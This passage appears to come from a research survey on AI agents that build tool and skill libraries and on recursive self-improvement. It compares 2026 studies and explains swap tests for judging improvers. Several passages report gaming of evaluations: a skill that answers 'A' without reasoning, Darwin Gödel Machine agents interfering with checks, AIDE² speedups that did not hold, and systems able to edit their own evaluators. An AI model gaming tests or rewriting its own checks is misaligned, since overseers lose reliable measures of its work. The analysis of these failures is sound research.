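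Weak models have a low u. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in 25% of its attempts and, according to a model that judged the records, followed it in 14% of those. That means it loaded and followed a skill in about 4% of all attempts, compared with 72% for Opus 4.6. In one case, Qwen3-32B chose the right skill but put the request for it inside a longer message, which the harness rejected. In another, it loaded a skill for turning an essay into an audiobook but didn't try the alternatives the skill listed when the first method failed. Qwen3-235B loaded skills as often as Opus 4.6 but followed them less than half as often.

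Some models call stored skills but do not adapt them. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same expert-written robot skills and two rounds of feedback. Four configurations started with success rates of 43–45%. Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 rose to 74% and 64%, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5 reached only 48% and 46%. In their first programs, the two that improved most had written 24% and 12% of the lines themselves, compared with 4–7% for a group of models that included the other two. Chen and colleagues call expert skills "a boundary for weaker models but a scaffold for stronger ones". "Weaker" must mean weaker at this task, since GPT-6 Astra performed best on SEAR's real robots when it controlled them live. Because people wrote the skills, the experiment is better evidence of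 how models use a library than of how they build one.

For strong models, a low 1 − b limits the gain, and 1 − b depends on the benchmark as much as on the model. A model that scores 95% cannot gain more than 5 points, however good its library. If the strong model in the example were given harder tasks and solved only half of them alone, the same u and h would give a gain of 15 points. SEAR offers a small real example. The library added an average of 0.4 points to Opus 5's score on the four easier groups, where the model already solved more than 90% of the tasks, and 6.1 points on RoboLab, where it solved 62%.

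Harder tasks leave more room for improvement but do not guarantee it. Opus 4.6 gained only 3.6 points on MCP-Atlas, where it had failed 39% of the tasks, and 5.8 points on SkillsBench, where it had failed 74%. It usually followed the skills it loaded, so the stored material probably did not contain what it needed. Skills prepared by people raised SkillsBench scores by much more. All four models in the Live-SWE-agent study gained from writing tools during the task, including one that already solved 74% of the issues. The RoboLab results also suggest that gains depend on what is stored. On the same tasks, GPT-5.6-sol's own library lowered its score by 4.5 points, while Opus 5's library raised it by 13.7.

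## What happens to the gains as the library grows

In most published long runs, most of the gain comes early. Some runs later lose what they had gained, and a few keep improving slowly. Much of this evidence concerns written skills or edits to the whole harness, but one long experiment changed only a library of executable tools.

### Yunjue Agent: 97 tools for 2,500 questions

Yunjue Agent starts with an empty tool library. Its prompts and workflow are fixed, and it has no store of written advice. For each question, a component called the Manager looks for useful tools in the library. If a needed tool is missing, the Manager has the Tool Developer write it as a Python function. The Executor then works on the question and can pause to request another tool, such as a parser for an unexpected file format.

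The agent takes 16 questions at a time and merges similar tools after each batch. If it wrote a web scraper for each of three questions, it merges them into one.

*Yunjue Agent Tech Report* describes a run with Gemini 3 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. The agent made only 97 tools and answered 48.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for Gemini 3 Pro with web search and a Python interpreter. It again started with an empty library on two benchmarks that require a lot of searching, where it led by 16.9 points (DeepSearchQA) and 15.1 points (FinSearchComp). Most of the comparison scores came from other publications, so the testing conditions may have differed.

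The developers then repeated four benchmarks, this time starting with the library from HLE.

| Benchmark | Questions | Accuracy (%), empty start | Accuracy (%), HLE library | New tools, empty start | New tools, HLE library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSearchQA | 900 | 73.5 | 74.6 | 34 | 23 |
| FinSearchComp | 391 | 65.0 | 65.4 | 18 | 8 |
| xbench-ScienceQA | 100 | 76.5 | 80.2 | 13 | 0 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 100 | 59.7 | 60.6 | 16 | 0 |

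Starting with the old library instead of an empty one cut the number of new tools by 32 to 100%, but raised accuracy by only 0.4 to 3.7 percentage points. The 32% figure, from DeepSearchQA, is doubtful because the report gives two counts of the new tools made when starting with an empty library, 34 in one table and 16 in another. If 16 is right, the old library did not reduce tool-making on DeepSearchQA.

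Accuracy may have risen only slightly because the library already covered what the new questions needed, or because the agent was no longer limited by its tools but by other problems, such as faulty reasoning or missing knowledge. The comparison in the table cannot show which explanation is right, because an agent that starts with nothing can write the dozen or so tools it lacks and soon catch up.

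In a more informative experiment, the developers froze the library at four points during the HLE run and tested each version on 200 questions, with tool-writing switched off. Accuracy rose sharply between the versions saved 10% and 40% of the way through the run, and only a little after that. A very small library therefore held the agent back, but one built from about 1,000 questions mostly did not. Both readings seem partly right. The library covered the common needs fairly early. The agent still failed on about half of HLE, and from then on most of those failures had causes that its new tools did not fix. The agent may also have failed to notice when a tool would have helped.

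The library's contents fit this account. The tools the agent used most across the five benchmarks were ones a developer could have supplied at the start: tools for searching the web, fetching the text of a page and evaluating mathematical expressions.

The small number of tools partly results from the design. The Manager's prompt favors existing tools, discourages tools for a single topic, and forbids any tool that merely combines others. By contrast, the system in *Memento-Skills* (2026) started with 5 skills and had 235 after learning from HLE. The ban on combinations also rules out building functions from earlier functions, which is how DreamCoder made its most impressive progress. Yunjue Agent's run is therefore weaker evidence about libraries whose tools can call one another.

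### Measuring when a library has settled

The developers of Yunjue Agent track the library with a ratio they call Evolutionary Generality Loss (EGL):

EGL = tools created so far / tool calls so far

The ratio falls whenever the agent creates fewer new tools per call than its average up to that point. If the agent stops making tools but calls continue at a steady rate, EGL shrinks toward zero in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps.

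EGL can show that a library has stopped growing, but not that the agent performs well. It would fall just as smoothly if the agent kept calling bad tools, or if the Tool Developer broke and produced nothing. The developers compare EGL to the training loss of a neural network, but unlike a training loss, EGL doesn't measure errors. With GPT-5 in place of Gemini 3 Pro, the agent made 75 tools on DeepSearchQA and scored 70.6%, slightly less than it scored using Gemini with far fewer tools.

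A library that has stopped growing may also start again. Between questions 2,000 and 2,400 of HLE, tool-making increased as the questions moved from mostly mathematics to the social sciences and other fields.

In a further test on 200 questions, GPT-5 agents with a library scored between 47.5 and 51.5%, while GPT-5 with a Python interpreter and no library scored 40.0%. The cost per question was similar, at $0.59 to $0.74 with a library and $0.71 without. About 18% of interpreter runs failed, compared with less than 1% of tool calls.

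This is good evidence that using tested functions works better than writing new code each time, but weaker evidence that accumulating tools helps. An agent that shared its tools after every 2 questions scored 48.0%, and one that shared them after every 16 scored 51.5%. If early access to other questions' tools mattered much, the first agent should have scored higher. But the difference is small enough to be chance, and larger batches also give the merging step more versions of a tool to choose from.

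### Why gains level off

Common needs come up first, so the first tools that an agent saves tend to be the ones it will use most. Let p_k be the share of tasks that need tool k, and suppose that each task needs exactly one tool and that the agent saves every tool it writes. After n tasks, the share of future tasks that the library covers is, on average,

1 − Σ p_k (1 − p_k)^n

For example, suppose ten common tools each suit 5% of tasks and 500 rare tools each suit 0.1%. After 100 tasks the agent has about 58 tools, which cover 54% of future tasks. After 1,000 tasks it has about 326 tools, which cover 82%. The ten common tools account for 50 of those percentage points, and the other 316 tools account for only 32. Many of the rare tools would never save as much work as it took to write and store them, since the agent uses each on one task in a thousand.

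*When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (Yin, Liu and Qi, 2026) measures how soon improvement stops. Its main experiments use SkillOpt, which revises a document of written advice rather than executable tools. In each round, a model proposes a revision, and SkillOpt keeps it only if it scores higher on a fixed set of validation questions. The table shows DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy on unseen questions.

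| Benchmark | Original (%) | Early version (%) | Version after the full run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA (factual questions) | 77.2 | 82.4 (round 1) | 82.0 (40 rounds) |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.0 | 97.4 (round 1) | 98.2 (40 rounds) |
| OfficeQA (office documents) | 14.5 | 32.6 (round 4) | 33.7 (16 rounds) |

On SearchQA and GSM8K, a single round produced nearly all the improvement, and the other 39 rounds made no statistically clear difference.

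Yin and colleagues chose the early versions with a rule for detecting a stall. For each validation question, let X be 1 if the proposed version corrects a wrong answer, −1 if it spoils a right one, and 0 if nothing changes. The rule starts with a total of 1 and, for each question, multiplies it by

1 + λ(ε − X)

Here ε is the smallest average gain that would justify another round, set at 0.01, and λ controls how much each answer changes the total. If λ is 0.4, an unchanged answer multiplies the total by 1.004, a corrected one by about 0.60 and a spoiled one by about 1.40. The run stops when the total reaches 20. If the proposals changed no answers, this would take about 750 answers, or just under four rounds of 200 questions.

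The rule also starts a new total in every round, so early successes cannot hide a later stall. It then returns the version from just before the stall seems to have begun. On SearchQA, it stopped the run after round 4 and saved 92% of the tokens.

Improvement sometimes lasts longer. With Qwen3-32B on SearchQA, the estimated stall began in round 9. On SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks, validation accuracy rose from 37.5% to 70% over 16 rounds, with gains as late as round 11, and the stopping rule never ended the run. Improvement probably lasted longer there because spreadsheet work involves many separate procedures, so the agent has more to learn than on a benchmark whose questions all have the same form.

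Progress can also depend on how well the system judges its failures. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) describes 123 rounds in which a robot attempted tasks, a harness judged each step, and a coding agent proposed fixes. The agent could write new code, which had to pass physical tests, or ask for another model, such as one that plans how to grasp an object. The first 36 rounds were productive for discovery, but some of the progress came after people repaired the evaluator.

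In one case, the researchers changed the evaluator so that it reported when no camera could see the target. The agent then asked for a model that chooses better viewpoints and found a bug in its planner, which had marked the robot's own starting position as an obstacle. It requested a repair and then built a skill for looking around. In another case, the agent worked out how to reach the top shelf once the evaluator reported correctly on regions of the scene. Only people could change the evaluator, so the agent could not have made either correction. More skills would not have helped much while the feedback did not show what was wrong.

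### When the tasks change

An agent's performance on similar tasks may level off because it has little left to learn. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more varied work, with 100 tasks in each of five fields, including law, finance and healthcare. The tasks become harder and often require procedures that were useful earlier. After each task, the agent receives feedback and may write or revise skills, which are documents.

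Agents that worked through the sequence did better than agents that started each task afresh in 14 of 15 combinations of model and field, counting only tasks that both answered validly. The average gain was 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1. These averages do not show whether the gain grew between, say, the twentieth task and the hundredth.

The skills themselves may have contributed little. Guan and colleagues also tested agents that kept their earlier conversations and feedback but could not save skills, using two models in three fields. These agents averaged 0.585, about the same as the agents with skills (0.582) and well above the agents that started afresh (0.469). However, keeping everything in context becomes difficult as a history grows, so a library might have more of an advantage over thousands of tasks.

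Skills and plain context tied overall, but the results differed by type of task. Skills did better in five of six comparisons on questions with one exact answer, and tied in the sixth. On open-ended questions, plain context did better in five of six. Guan and colleagues suggest that skills help an agent repeat a fixed procedure or format, but can keep it close to earlier solutions when a task calls for something new.

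### When the tools change

A larger library can make an agent perform worse even if every tool in it works. Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026) studied this in *EVOHARNESSBENCH* by adding tools in stages, starting with the ones that most tasks need. The agents did not write these tools, so the experiment separates the effect of a library's size from an agent's skill at building one.

As the catalog grew, performance on earlier tasks fell by 12.1%, although the model's weights were the same and every tool those tasks required was still available. On a set of business-software tasks, however, agents passed 30.2% with the growing catalog and 26.0% with only the tools listed as necessary for each task. The extra tools apparently gave agents other ways to succeed, but agents used almost three times as many tokens with the larger catalog.

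Ke and colleagues also tested GEPA, which rewrites the agent's prompts between stages, and Meta-Harness, which rewrites the code of its harness. Both improved performance on earlier tasks. On the second set of tasks, however, their scores for adapting to newly introduced tasks fell to −28.5% and −11.1%. These results suggest that protecting old abilities can interfere with new ones, but the agents passed only about 7 of the 63 tasks in that set, too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably.

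### Useful versions that later fail

Comparing only the first and last versions of an agent can miss large swings in between. *SEAGym* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) followed AHE, a method that can edit any part of an agent's harness, through five passes over 80 tasks. The original agent solved 34 tasks and the final one solved 43. The final agent solved 13 tasks that the original had failed, and failed 4 that the original had solved.

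After the fourth pass, the agent solved only 6 tasks. An edit had broken the harness's message-building code, which caused failures even on tasks unrelated to the edit's purpose. The fifth pass repaired the code, and the agent immediately regained most of its lost ability. This kind of collapse is a greater risk when editing the whole harness than when adding tools to a library, because a faulty tool usually harms only the tasks that call it.

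Another run, which practiced only on HLE questions, did not recover. Its version from the third pass succeeded 47.3% of the time on unseen tasks, but its final version solved none of them. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the first run recovered because it also practiced on command-line tasks, which exposed faults in the harness more clearly. With only one run of each kind, luck could also explain the difference.

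Larger batches of evidence did not always lead to better edits. When the method learned from 20 tasks at a time, success on unseen tasks rose by 9.1 points. It fell by 14.5 points with batches of 10 and by 16.4 with batches of 80. Small batches give the model little evidence for each edit, while large ones give it more records than it can examine closely. But a single bad edit can ruin a run, so these results are too few to show which batch size is best.

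### Crowding, stale entries and over-specialization

Three mechanisms explain much of the harm. The first is crowding, in which additional entries make it harder to choose the right one. Li reports that in a controlled test, models chose well among 16 to 64 skills, less well among about 128, and much worse among 256. There is no universal limit, because the decline depends on how similar the entries are and how the agent searches them. Arranging skills in a hierarchy, for example, reduces the decline.

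Individual entries can also grow. In *SkillZip* (2026), written skills reached about five times their original length after five rounds of revision, because each round added rules and exceptions without consolidating the old ones. If the agent loads such a document for every task, the overhead also grows about fivefold.

An entry becomes stale when something it depends on changes and it is not updated. Suppose the library in the running example moves its publication dates to a different field. The agent's parser may then return no date for thousands of books. A parser that crashed would be easier to repair because the crash would alert the agent to the problem.

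Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, tested whether agents keep written memories and skills up to date. They built 18 simulated workplaces and made 26 changes without telling the agents. Kimi-K3 scored an average of 74 with stored experience and 22 without it. However, the experiment favored stored experience because limits on the agents' actions made information harder to rediscover.

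None of the 20 models correctly recorded more than 38% of the necessary updates after the first task that a change affected. An agent might find that a folder had moved, complete its task, and leave the old location in its notes. It would get a perfect score for that task but have to find the folder again next time. Some agents made the missing updates during later tasks, and others rewrote an entry and lost details that were still correct.

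A library entry is over-specialized when it suits the tasks that produced it better than later tasks. The effect can be gradual, as when SEAR's robot programs succeeded less often the further a test was from their practice. Yin and colleagues describe a cruder case on LiveMath, a mathematics benchmark. After a long period with little improvement, SkillOpt accepted a skill with the instruction to answer "A" without reasoning. Accuracy jumped because "A" was the correct choice unusually often.

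### What pruning, merging and held-out tests achieve

Pruning removes entries that seem useless or harmful. In *Selm* (2026), a library of five written skills for spreadsheet tasks scored 17.5% on the questions used to guide its revision. Adding five more skills did not change the score. In the next round, the system added two skills and voted down four, and accuracy rose to 30.0%. The rise may have come from the pruning, the two new skills, or both.

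A system can improve even if it deletes most of the skills it writes. The system in *SkillFlow* (2026) created about 63 skills during one run and ended with 11, which covered all seven types of task. It also trained the model that used the skills, so the model may have learned part of what the deleted ones contained. If the model's weights are fixed, the agent loses a deleted skill unless it can write it again.

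Merging kept Yunjue Agent's library below the size at which models in Li's example began to choose tools badly. Neither merging nor pruning deals directly with outdated tools. A tool can be unique and often used but still rely on an old file format, so a person or an automated process has to rerun its tests when the format changes.

Held-out tests, which use tasks that played no part in the revisions, are the best protection against over-specialization. In SEAGym, a method called TF-GRPO gained 17.1 points on the validation tasks used to choose its best version, but only 3.6 points on unseen tasks of the same kind, and it lost 2.5 points on tasks from different fields. Validation gains alone would not have distinguished it from AHE, which also gained 17.1 points on the validation tasks but gained 9.1 on the unseen tasks of the same kind and 6.3 on those from different fields.

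Such tests are most useful if the system also keeps its earlier versions. The run that practiced only on HLE could have returned its version from the third pass instead of the broken final one. On LiveMath, Yin and colleagues' rule stopped the run at round 8, well before the skill that answered "A" appeared in round 16, and returned the version from round 1. The rule stopped the run because progress had ended, not because it detected the trick. If the trick had appeared in round 2, the rule might have counted it as a large improvement.

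### Where accumulation kept helping

*SciToolAgent-Evo* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a library that continued to help as it grew. The agent plans scientific analyses using a catalog of about 500 tools for biology, chemistry and materials science. At the start, it has full descriptions of half the tools and minimal information about the rest. When it uses an unfamiliar tool successfully, it writes a fuller description and adds the tool to its known set. It also saves workflows and written advice, while the model's weights stay the same.

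The table shows its progress with GPT-5.4-mini.

| Practice completed | Tools added | Workflows saved | Correct plans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 47.3 |
| 25% | 39 | 80 | 67.0 |
| 50% | 62 | 147 | 68.1 |
| 75% | 69 | 214 | 71.4 |
| 100% | 76 | 268 | 73.6 |

Three quarters of the gain came in the first quarter of practice, much as in the other studies. Accuracy then rose by another 6.6 points, even though the number of workflows more than tripled. The percentages are consistent with a test of 91 tasks, which would make this later rise only six more tasks solved. That is modest evidence of continued improvement and better evidence that crowding had not begun to reduce accuracy.

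The tools improved accuracy more than the written workflows and advice did. When Tang and colleagues prevented the agent from adding unfamiliar tools to its known set, accuracy fell from 67.2% to 51.5% on the full test. Removing the workflows lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, and removing the advice lowered it by 1.6. Practice helped most on long tasks. Without it, accuracy fell by 5.7 points on tasks that needed one or two tools and by 22.4 points on those that needed five to ten, where a single wrong choice can ruin the plan.

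These conditions were unusually favorable. People had written the tools, so the agent did not fill its library with faulty code. The researchers had also generated the tasks from the same catalog, which made it likely that a tool learned in practice would be useful again. An agent that writes its own tools for unpredictable requests has neither advantage. Even here, the agent could gain only so much by learning more of the catalog, because by the end of practice it was already finding 88% of the initially unknown tools that the test tasks required.

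## When an agent also gets better at improving itself

In most of the systems described so far, the library changes but the procedure for writing, testing and keeping tools stays the same. An agent that could also improve this procedure might get more out of each later round. Researchers can test this by giving the old and new versions of the agent the same system to improve and the same budget, then comparing the results. In the few experiments of this kind, the improved agent has often done somewhat better. None of these experiments has shown improvement speeding up or isolated the effect of stored tools.

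### The test for recursion

Let G(H, e) be the average improvement that an evolver e makes to a harness H within a fixed budget:

G(H, e) = average of J(f, H′) − J(f, H)

Here H′ is the harness that e produces from H, and J is the score on tasks that played no part in choosing the changes. A later evolver e_1 is a better improver than an earlier one e_0 if

G(H, e_1) > G(H, e_0)

for the same H and the same budget. Chen and colleagues, who audited 90 papers on recursive self-improvement, call this comparison a swap test.

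Suppose the librarian's agent completes 70% of its catalog tasks, up from 40% a year ago. The librarian gives last year's agent and this year's agent $100 each to improve separate copies of a harness for a different job, answering questions about old maps. The harness starts out completing 30% of its tasks. If last year's agent raises that to 38% and this year's raises it to 45%, and the difference holds up when the librarian repeats the experiment, the agent has become better at improving harnesses. If both reach 38%, the agent has improved only at cataloging.

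The rise from 40% to 70% is not enough to tell whether the agent got better at improving systems, and a longer rise would not be either, because the agent and the system it was improving changed together. Chen and colleagues give an example in which two systems, A and B, both score zero, and any improver can add 0.1 to A and 0.8 to B. If researchers observe the earlier improver only on A and the later one only on B, the later one looks eight times as good, although the two are equally able. A better improver can also make smaller gains because little is left to fix. Both improvers therefore have to start from the same system, not just from systems with equal scores.

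Experiments also show that a model that is better at tasks is not always better at improving another model. *RSI-Env* (2026) compared a model that improved itself with two stronger models, Sol and Astra, that acted as its teachers. In one setup, the model scored 18.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, when it taught itself, 13.5% when Sol taught it and 6.7% when Astra did. The teachers did better on some other measures. In two of the setups, they used only about 1 to 7 hours of a 30-hour allowance, while the model teaching itself used 25 to 29, so effort may explain part of the difference. The result fits the earlier finding that weak and strong evolvers write similarly useful updates.

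A more common experiment runs the whole loop twice, once with an improver that can change and once with one that cannot. This shows whether letting the improver change improves results over a run. But the two runs soon produce different systems, so their improvers are no longer working on the same system. Of the 26 papers in the audit that claimed a better improver, 7 reported this comparison, 9 reported a looser one, such as a comparison with a different method, and 3 reported no comparison.

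Passing the swap test once establishes one step of recursion, but showing that the process is speeding up requires a series of swap tests in which the advantage grows. The cost of finding the better improver also matters, and *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) includes finding and assessing the revised mechanism in the improvement budget. An agent that spends $10,000 to become a better improver and saves $50 on each later improvement needs 200 improvements to recover the money.

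### A parser, a test writer and a rule for keeping tools

A date parser would normally fail the test. This year's agent could read the dates on maps more quickly, but it would write, check and choose new tools exactly as last year's agent did. If the new job also involved dates, the agent might appear to pass because it could copy the parser into the harness instead of writing one. It would then start with part of the answer without having become better at finding answers. Chen and colleagues rejected one published comparison because the state that the later system inherited likewise carried parts of solutions into the new tasks.

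An agent could get better at improving itself by storing a tool that writes tests for its other tools, because testing new tools is part of improving. Suppose each new tool costs $1 to write and 40% of them work. A working tool adds 2 points to the agent's score, and a faulty one removes 1 point. With $20, an agent without the testing tool writes 20 tools, of which 8 work and 12 don't, for a net gain of 4 points. An agent with the testing tool spends another 25 cents testing each new tool, so it can afford only 16, of which about 6 work. If its tests catch 90% of the faulty tools and reject none of the working ones, it keeps about one faulty tool and gains about 12 points.

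The same test writer can also make the agent worse at improving itself. If faulty tools did no harm, the original agent would gain 16 points and the improved one about 13, because the improved agent would spend money on testing that could have bought more tools. The benefit also disappears if the tests are wrong, as tests written by models often are. Even a test writer that does make the agent better at improving itself may not lead to further gains.

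When an agent edits its rule for keeping tools, it changes the improver directly, but it may make the improver worse. Suppose the librarian's agent keeps every tool that runs without an error. If it changes the rule to require correct answers on three records whose dates are known, it will probably pass the test. If it instead keeps every tool it rates as useful, its library will grow faster and it will record more successes, but the tools may be no better. Someone therefore has to score the resulting harness by a standard the agent cannot edit. In the audit, 14 of the 90 systems could change their own evaluator, scoring guide or tests, and 8 of those papers reported no fixed outside reference to govern the changes.

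There is still a good reason to let the rule change. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) explains that a self-editing agent's progress slows or stalls once it has learned everything a fixed evaluator can distinguish. Its system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, improves its evaluators along with its agents. According to Chen and colleagues, the system checks each new evaluator against a fixed reference, but it scores agents with a panel that includes its own grader. An agent that writes mathematical proofs beat a system designed by people when that grader was on the panel, but without the grader it scored 4.03, about the same as the human-designed system's 4.08.

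### Agents that edit their own code

The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), which Eric Zelikman and colleagues presented in 2024, starts with a short program called an improver. The improver takes another program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for better versions and returns the best one. STOP then runs the improver on the improver's own code, while the model's weights and the scoring method stay fixed. STOP worked on small algorithmic problems, such as finding a hidden pattern in noisy data, and was not a general coding agent.

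STOP used a swap test to compare the original improver with later versions on the same unseen tasks, starting from the same initial solutions. Chen and colleagues classify the result as mixed. The self-improved improver did better than the original with GPT-4, but not with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. A loop that works with a strong model may therefore not help a weaker one.

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, applied the idea to an agent that can work on ordinary software. The agent can edit all of its own code, including its prompts, tools and helper agents. After each round, the system tests the new version and calculates

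U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds)

with cost and time capped at $10 and 300 seconds per problem. It halves the result if the agent runs out of time. The version with the highest value so far then writes the next one. The models' weights and this formula stay the same throughout.

Over 15 rounds, the agent's success rate on 50 issues from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to a high of 53%. The run cost about $7,000. The agent began with a tool that could only overwrite whole files, and it soon wrote better editing tools. In round 9 it added a tool that finds where a program defines a given name. The success rate fell to 27% in round 13 before reaching its high in round 14.

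Luck can account for only part of this rise. If no edit had made any difference, picking the highest of 16 scores on 50 issues would still produce a gain of about 9 points on average, assuming independent errors. The actual gain was 36 points. But the same issues guided the edits, so the agent might have gained less on others. The agent improved little in a separate run on competition mathematics and science questions, where the underlying reasoning model already did well alone. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the added components interrupted the model's reasoning.

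The Self-Improving Coding Agent does not pass the test for recursion, because no one compared its early and late versions as improvers of the same starting agent. The late version was plausibly the better improver, since better editing tools help an agent edit itself as well as other software. The rule for choosing the next improver relies on the best problem solver also being the best improver. Chen and colleagues cite later work on self-modifying coding agents, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, in which an agent's own score could diverge from the performance of the agents it produced.

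The Darwin Gödel Machine, developed by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, keeps an archive of many versions of an agent instead of always building on the best one. It picks a version from the archive, has it rewrite its own code, tests the result and adds it to the archive if it still works. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical agent that, according to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*, can rewrite any part of its code if it first proves that the change is beneficial. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on tests instead of proofs. Its success rate on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%, while the model's weights and the method of choosing versions stayed fixed.

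Tests are easier to cheat than proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers recorded cases in which an agent raised its score by interfering with a check instead of correcting the fault it was meant to detect. Such an agent would count as a better improver in a swap test scored by the same check. The developers also compared the system with a version whose improver stayed fixed, but this is the looser comparison of two whole runs, so the Darwin Gödel Machine does not pass either.

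Its successor, *Hyperagents* (2026), makes the improvement procedure editable too. Agents that first practiced reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots then moved to grading answers to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. They improved faster and ended with higher scores than agents that started from scratch. In another run, the system started with an existing grader that scored 0.670 and, after 200 rounds, produced one that scored 0.700.

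This suggests that something useful carried over, but it may not have been skill at making improvements. Chen and colleagues point out that the experiment transferred both the part of the agent that does tasks and the part that makes improvements, so the two groups started from different systems. The rise from 0.670 to 0.700 compares the final grader with the initial one, not with the grader an unpracticed improver would have produced from the same starting point.

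### Tools for self-modification

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) comes closest to addressing whether stored tools can make an agent better at improving itself. It gave an agent an editable copy of its own code and records of its earlier attempts to modify itself, but no tasks or scores. Each revised agent then made the next revision. Two lines of agents ran for ten generations and shared their records. The model's weights, the spending limits and the program that runs the agent stayed fixed.

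Many of the changes were tools the agents could use to modify themselves. The agents wrote tools for replacing an exact passage of text, viewing a range of lines and searching with a limit on the output. By the seventh generation, both lineages had a tool for reading the long records of earlier attempts, and they later added filters and links between each tool call and its result.

These changes also helped with ordinary tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, one of the final agents raised success from 43.8% to 55.1% with a GPT model and from 65.2% to 73.0% with a DeepSeek model. The search cost $6.52 with GPT and $4.03 with DeepSeek, compared with about $7,000 for the Self-Improving Coding Agent. Much of that difference comes from using newer, cheaper models and not testing on tasks during the search.

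Yang and colleagues also ran the search with the original agent making every revision, and with no access to the records. The table shows the average success rate of the two final agents on 120 issues from SWE-bench Verified.

| Version | GPT (%) | DeepSeek (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 75.0 | 81.7 |
| Search without records | 74.2 | 83.8 |
| Search with a fixed improver | 74.6 | 83.8 |
| Full search | 76.2 | 86.7 |

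When the improver could change, scores were 1.7 points higher with GPT and 2.9 points higher with DeepSeek. On 120 issues, 1.7 points is two issues per agent, which could easily be chance. SelfSearch again compares whole runs, so it does not pass the test. Researchers could easily test its agents by giving the first and last ones the same unfamiliar code to revise, with the same budget.

### Direct tests in 2026

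Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the test on AIDE², a system that improves an agent for AI research, in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. An outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent, which then works on tasks such as training models and designing algorithms within a fixed budget. The system keeps the rewrite if the inner agent's average score on hidden data is the highest so far. The outer agent used Claude Opus 4.7 and the inner agent used Gemini 3 Flash, both with fixed weights.

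In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that people had developed over two years scored 0.749. The number of accepted rewrites alone is weak evidence of improvement. Chen and colleagues calculate that a system that tries 99 useless changes and keeps every new high score will accept about four by luck. Two further AIDE² runs accepted two and four rewrites. The final agent's results on four benchmarks that were not used in the run are better evidence. It matched or beat the human-designed agent on all four, including one on weather forecasting.

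The new agents also cheated less. On a separate set of programming tasks, their measured speedups failed to carry over to real use in 32% of cases, down from 55%. The rate for the human-designed agent was 39%.

The human-designed agent did all the rewriting in this run, so the improver stayed fixed. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test. They took the best agent from the first half of the run and had two outer agents improve it: the agent itself and the human-designed one. Each made three attempts of 50 steps. The average final score was 0.780 when the agent improved itself and 0.782 when the human-designed agent improved it.

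The self-improved agent got close to its final score in about 20 steps, while the other agent took about 40. But Srikanth and colleagues consider three attempts too few to support a conclusion, so AIDE² has not passed the test. The test was hard because the other agent was the product of two years' work. A comparison with the simple agent that began the run would show more directly whether the rewrites made the agent a better improver.

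*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports a clearer success with a system that can change a model's training data, weights and harness, and can also revise the policy that decides which of these to work on. After one round of improvement, the researchers gave the original policy and the revised one the same system and budget. The original policy added 4.9 points, and the revised one added 7.2.

This passes the test for one step. But the gains shrank each round whether or not the system could revise its policy. They totaled 26.2 points over five rounds with revision and 20.7 without, so a better improver delayed the slowdown but did not prevent it. The researchers also budgeted separately for revising the policy, so the test's equal budgets leave out the resources spent on revision. And because the system trains the model, the gains were not made with fixed weights.

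Chen and colleagues found two other papers that reported this test at a matched budget, and both sets of results favored the later improver. But in one, the same model acted as agent, evaluator and optimizer. Scores from model judges rose, while results stayed flat on two benchmarks that check answers by running code.

### Remembering past edits

*Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a written memory of earlier changes makes an improver better. In each of ten rounds, one model proposes five changes to a harness and another chooses among them. The memory groups the chosen changes by the problem they were meant to solve. For each change, it records the reason, the tasks the change was expected to fix, and the result of trying it. Both models read the whole memory before deciding on the next change. Their weights and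 those of the model that does the tasks stay fixed.

The researchers first improved a harness on one benchmark and then continued on another, either with the harness alone or with the harness and the memory. For coding tasks, they repeated the process ten times. The memory led to a higher final score in 9 of the 10 pairs, by an average of 2.36 points (p = 0.003).

The memory made a larger difference when the task-solving model changed. A harness that had evolved with Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68.4 on office tasks when Gemini 3.8 Flash used it, below the 73.9 that Gemini scored with the original, simpler harness. Further improvement raised the score to 73.4 without the memory and to 84.8 with it. Without the memory, the improver could not easily tell which inherited changes had suited only the old model. A list of problems without the edits and outcomes was less reliable. Across six changes of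 benchmark, results with this list ranged from 1.8 points worse to 2.4 points better than with no memory.

Self-Improvement Memory passes the test for one step, because both improvers start with the same harness and get the same number of rounds and proposals. However, the improver with the memory gets a longer prompt each time, so their token budgets are not equal. The memory also describes how this particular harness was developed, so it may help little with an unrelated one.

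There is no sign that the advantage keeps growing. Yu and colleagues passed a harness and its memory through four generations of Gemini models and compared the results with those from starting fresh with each model.

| Model | Fresh start (%) | Inherited harness and memory (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.4 | 22.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3 | 76.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.9 | 90.5 |
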